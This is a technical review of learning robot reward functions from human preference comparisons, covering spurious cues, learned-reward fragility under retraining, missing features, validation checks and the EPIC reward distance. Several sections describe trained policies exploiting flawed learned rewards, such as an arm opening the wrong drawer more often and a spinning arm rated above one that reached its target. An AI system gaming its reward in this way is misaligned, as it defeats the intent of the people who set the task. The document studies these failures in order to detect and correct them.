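Telling the program why a person preferred a run can rule out some wrong cues. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had a simulated arm handle the larger of two cubes. In the comparisons for the picking task, the larger cube was always red. A model that learned from camera images got 83.3 per cent of new comparisons right, but only 16.7 per cent once the researchers swapped the colours, because it had mostly learned to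 prefer red.

Their method converts a reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a direction in the space where the network represents runs. It splits each run's representation into a part along that direction and a remainder, and trains the first part to explain the preference by itself. The researchers also trained on four tasks together, two with a larger red cube and two with a larger blue one. When they swapped the colours, accuracy on picking was 53.3 per cent without reasons and 96.0 per cent with them.

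Not every label needs a reason. In a version that used the simulator's measurements instead of images, a model given reasons for a quarter of the pairs was 78.3 per cent accurate when the colours were swapped, compared with 54.0 per cent for an ordinary model given no reasons. However, a program supplied all the preferences and reasons, and real people may give vague or wrong reasons.

### Opening the wrong drawer

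The large pretrained reward models of 2026 can make a similar mistake. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated arm to open the middle of several drawers, with rewards from *Robometer*. They then ran the policies on a physical Franka arm, 120 times for each row of this table:

| Reward used for training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, physical | Wrong drawer, physical |
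|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| *Robometer* | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True task completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| *Robometer* with corrected images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

A researcher who tracked only the success rate would have seen it rise and concluded that the reward worked. RoboReward had the same effect in simulation.

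*Robometer* gave successful runs an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer runs 0.61, while the average over all runs was 0.32. Most failures involved little progress and scored low. To explain what training does with such scores, Luo and colleagues use a standard result for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy under that penalty satisfies

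new probability of a run ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. As an illustration, take β = 0.5 and suppose that every run of a given kind gets that kind's average score. Success then rises from 17 to 30 per cent and wrong-drawer runs from 14 to 23 per cent, fairly close to what happened. Successful runs did score slightly higher, but both outcomes scored well above the failures that they replaced.

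The correction in the last row removes the credit for moving the wrong object. After each simulated run, the program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name, such as a drawer the robot wrongly opened, back where it started. It then renders the images again and has *Robometer* score the new ones. This needs no labels, but it needs a simulator during training.

### A reward that works only once

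Researchers usually test a learned reward by evaluating the policy trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues instead froze the reward and trained new policies on it from scratch, as Ibarz and colleagues had done for Atari games.

One experiment used a simulated cheetah and 2,000 comparisons from a simulated teacher. It varied how much the original robot practised while the reward model was learning, up to 8 million steps in total. More practice made the original robot run better but made the new robots worse.

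McKinney and colleagues suspect this happens because the compared clips cover too narrow a range of behaviour. A robot that practises a lot between queries soon runs well, so most comparisons are between good clips. A new policy starts by flailing, and the reward model was trained on few comparisons that show which kinds of flailing lead towards running. If they are right, continuing to collect some comparisons of poor and middling behaviour should help, even after the robot has improved.

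Averaging several reward networks helped in a smaller test, a grid with two rooms where the robot earned reward for staying in one of them. The original robot rarely visited the other room, and a single network sometimes gave squares there a high reward by chance. Some new policies moved to those squares and earned almost no true reward. With an average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. The original robot performed about the same with one network or five, so the difference appeared only after retraining. McKinney and colleagues warn that these remedies may not work on larger tasks.

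*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports better results for rewards that start from a flawed formula and use feedback to correct it. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, though, performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than it had during the correction, so the paper recommends retraining for the same number of steps.

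This failure matters when researchers want to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a different robot. If they only need the policy they have already trained, it may not matter, because they can keep the policy and discard the reward.

### What the features leave out

A linear reward is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features. If a driver likes to stay slightly ahead of the car in the next lane and no feature measures that, no set of weights can represent that preference, however many questions the driver answers.

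The usual sign of a missing feature is that the model's accuracy on new comparisons stops improving while it is still disappointingly low. Inconsistent answers have much the same effect, so it is worth repeating some queries before concluding that a feature is missing. If the person answers the repeats consistently but the model still predicts those answers badly, the features probably leave something out.

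Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, learned an extra feature from the comparisons themselves. Their simulated car had four hand-written features: keeping to a lane, keeping its speed, heading along the road and avoiding the other car. They added a small neural network:

reward = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄ + w₅ × network(lane position, distance to other car, heading, speed)

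Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 queries, which the program first used to estimate the weights of the four original features. It then used 70 of the answers to train the network and adjust all five weights, and the other 30 to pick the best of 40 training attempts. On 75 further queries, the extra feature improved accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2 to 21 per cent. The exception was the driver whose answers the four original features already predicted best. The best routes for different drivers were almost identical with only the original features, but varied somewhat with the extra one.

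The extra feature needed no more training labels, but it could only use the measurements the network received. One driver's network favoured positions beside the other car but couldn't distinguish being ahead from being behind, because its input was a plain distance. Adding a measurement of whether the gap was growing or shrinking fixed this.

Deep reward models can also fail when they lack information that the true reward depends on. In another version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food from the reward model. The robot trained on this model brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4.0 per cent of the time, compared with 97.3 per cent when the reward model had the information. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time, even though its policy had no information about the food. The reward model therefore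 sometimes needs more sensors than the policy.

### What the checks cost

Four checks cover different parts of these problems. For a robot trained on 700 comparisons, at four seconds per answer, they might cost:

| Check | Extra labels | Human time | Extra practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out comparisons | 100 | 7 minutes | None |
| Fresh labels on the final policy | 100 | 7 minutes | A few runs |
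| Retraining from scratch, three times | 300 | 20 minutes | Three full training runs |
| Comparison with a known reward | None | None | A set of recorded steps |

The number of labels needed to check a learned reward doesn't depend on how many were used to train it, so a reward trained on 10 labels still takes a few hundred to check.

**Held-out comparisons** are human answers kept out of training and used to test the model's predictions. If a model gets 90 of 100 right, its true accuracy is probably between about 83 and 95 per cent. This test reveals memorising and some missing features, but not wrong cues that match the human answers throughout the data.

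An overall score can also hide a serious weakness. On runs of the starting policy in the drawer task, *Robometer* scored a random success above a random failure 85.0 per cent of the time. Against wrong-drawer failures alone, the figure was 53.9 per cent, barely better than chance. Those made up only 17 per cent of the failures, and *Robometer* handled the rest well:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

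Luo and colleagues recommend sorting the starting policy's runs by type of failure before any training. If a type of failure scores higher on average than the runs it could replace, training will probably make it more common. This rule predicted the outcome correctly in all nine of their simulated studies, including seven where they made the prediction beforehand. The check required 120 to 512 labelled runs, while a single training run used 5,040. It only covers types of failure that someone has already thought of.

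**Fresh labels on the final policy** test the reward model on the behaviour the robot has learned. People compare the new runs with one another and with older good ones, and the researchers check whether the model ranks them the same way. A few such comparisons would have exposed the spinning arm, because the model rated it above an arm that reached the target. This check can't reveal anything that the people comparing the runs can't see, such as the gap between the hand and the object. It can also miss rare failures. If one run in 100 goes wrong, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 randomly chosen runs will include no failures.

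**Retraining from scratch** is the only one of these checks that directly tests whether the reward can be reused. It needs few labels but a lot of practice, which may make it impractical on a physical robot. A bad result can also be caused by the learning algorithm rather than the reward.

A good result doesn't prove that the learned reward is right. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The robot goes to A, as it should. If something later blocks A, the robot goes to C, the user's last choice.

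### Comparing two reward functions directly

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance between reward functions, called EPIC, that doesn't require training a policy. Plain subtraction wouldn't work, because rewards that look different can lead to the same best policy. One reward might pay only at the goal, while another also pays for each step towards it and takes the payment back for each step away. In general, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every step from state s to state s′ leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever score Φ gives to each state. EPIC first removes any such addition:

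C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Capital S, A and S′ stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E averages over them. The program then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a set of steps:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. It is based on correlation, so it doesn't depend on a reward's scale or zero point, which preference comparisons often leave undetermined anyway.

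In a simulated maze, a reward learned from comparisons had a distance of 0.07 from the true reward, and a policy trained on it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Two rewards learned from demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and the policies trained on them did badly.

The measured distance between a learned reward and the true one depends on which steps the program includes. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matched the true one except that it rewarded a false goal more highly than the real goal. The distance was 0.00005 on steps from an expert, who never went near the false goal, but 0.40 on a mixture of expert and random steps. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues found that rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward on the training runs than rewards learned from perfect labels, but further from it on the states that the trained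 robots visited. It therefore makes sense to include the final policy's own steps.

EPIC also pairs states that no real step could connect, such as an arm on the left and then on the right a moment later. A learned reward's values for such jumps are arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) found that EPIC ranked two learned rewards for a simulated arm in the wrong order. The one it placed closer to the true reward led to a return of 32.8, and the other led to 82.3. The paper's own measure, which uses a transition model to stay close to possible steps, ranked them correctly. That measure works poorly when all the steps available from a state earn nearly the same reward, which is common for robots that act many times a second.

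*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of comparing rewards when the sample contains few of the possible steps. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance keeps the loss in return small relative to the overall size of the rewards, if the sample covers the steps that matter. But *STARC* (2023) proves that no measure of this type is "sound", which would require a small distance to guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies.

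The larger obstacle is that most tasks that call for human feedback have no true reward to compare against. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a reference reward once on a large set of human labels and measuring rewards learned from less feedback against it. That could be worth the effort for a shared benchmark but not for a single robot. They also suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, since a result that several of them share is more likely to be right. The datasets would have to differ in the features that could be confused with each other. If they all contained only large red cubes and small blue ones, for example, every model could learn to prefer red when people actually preferred large cubes.
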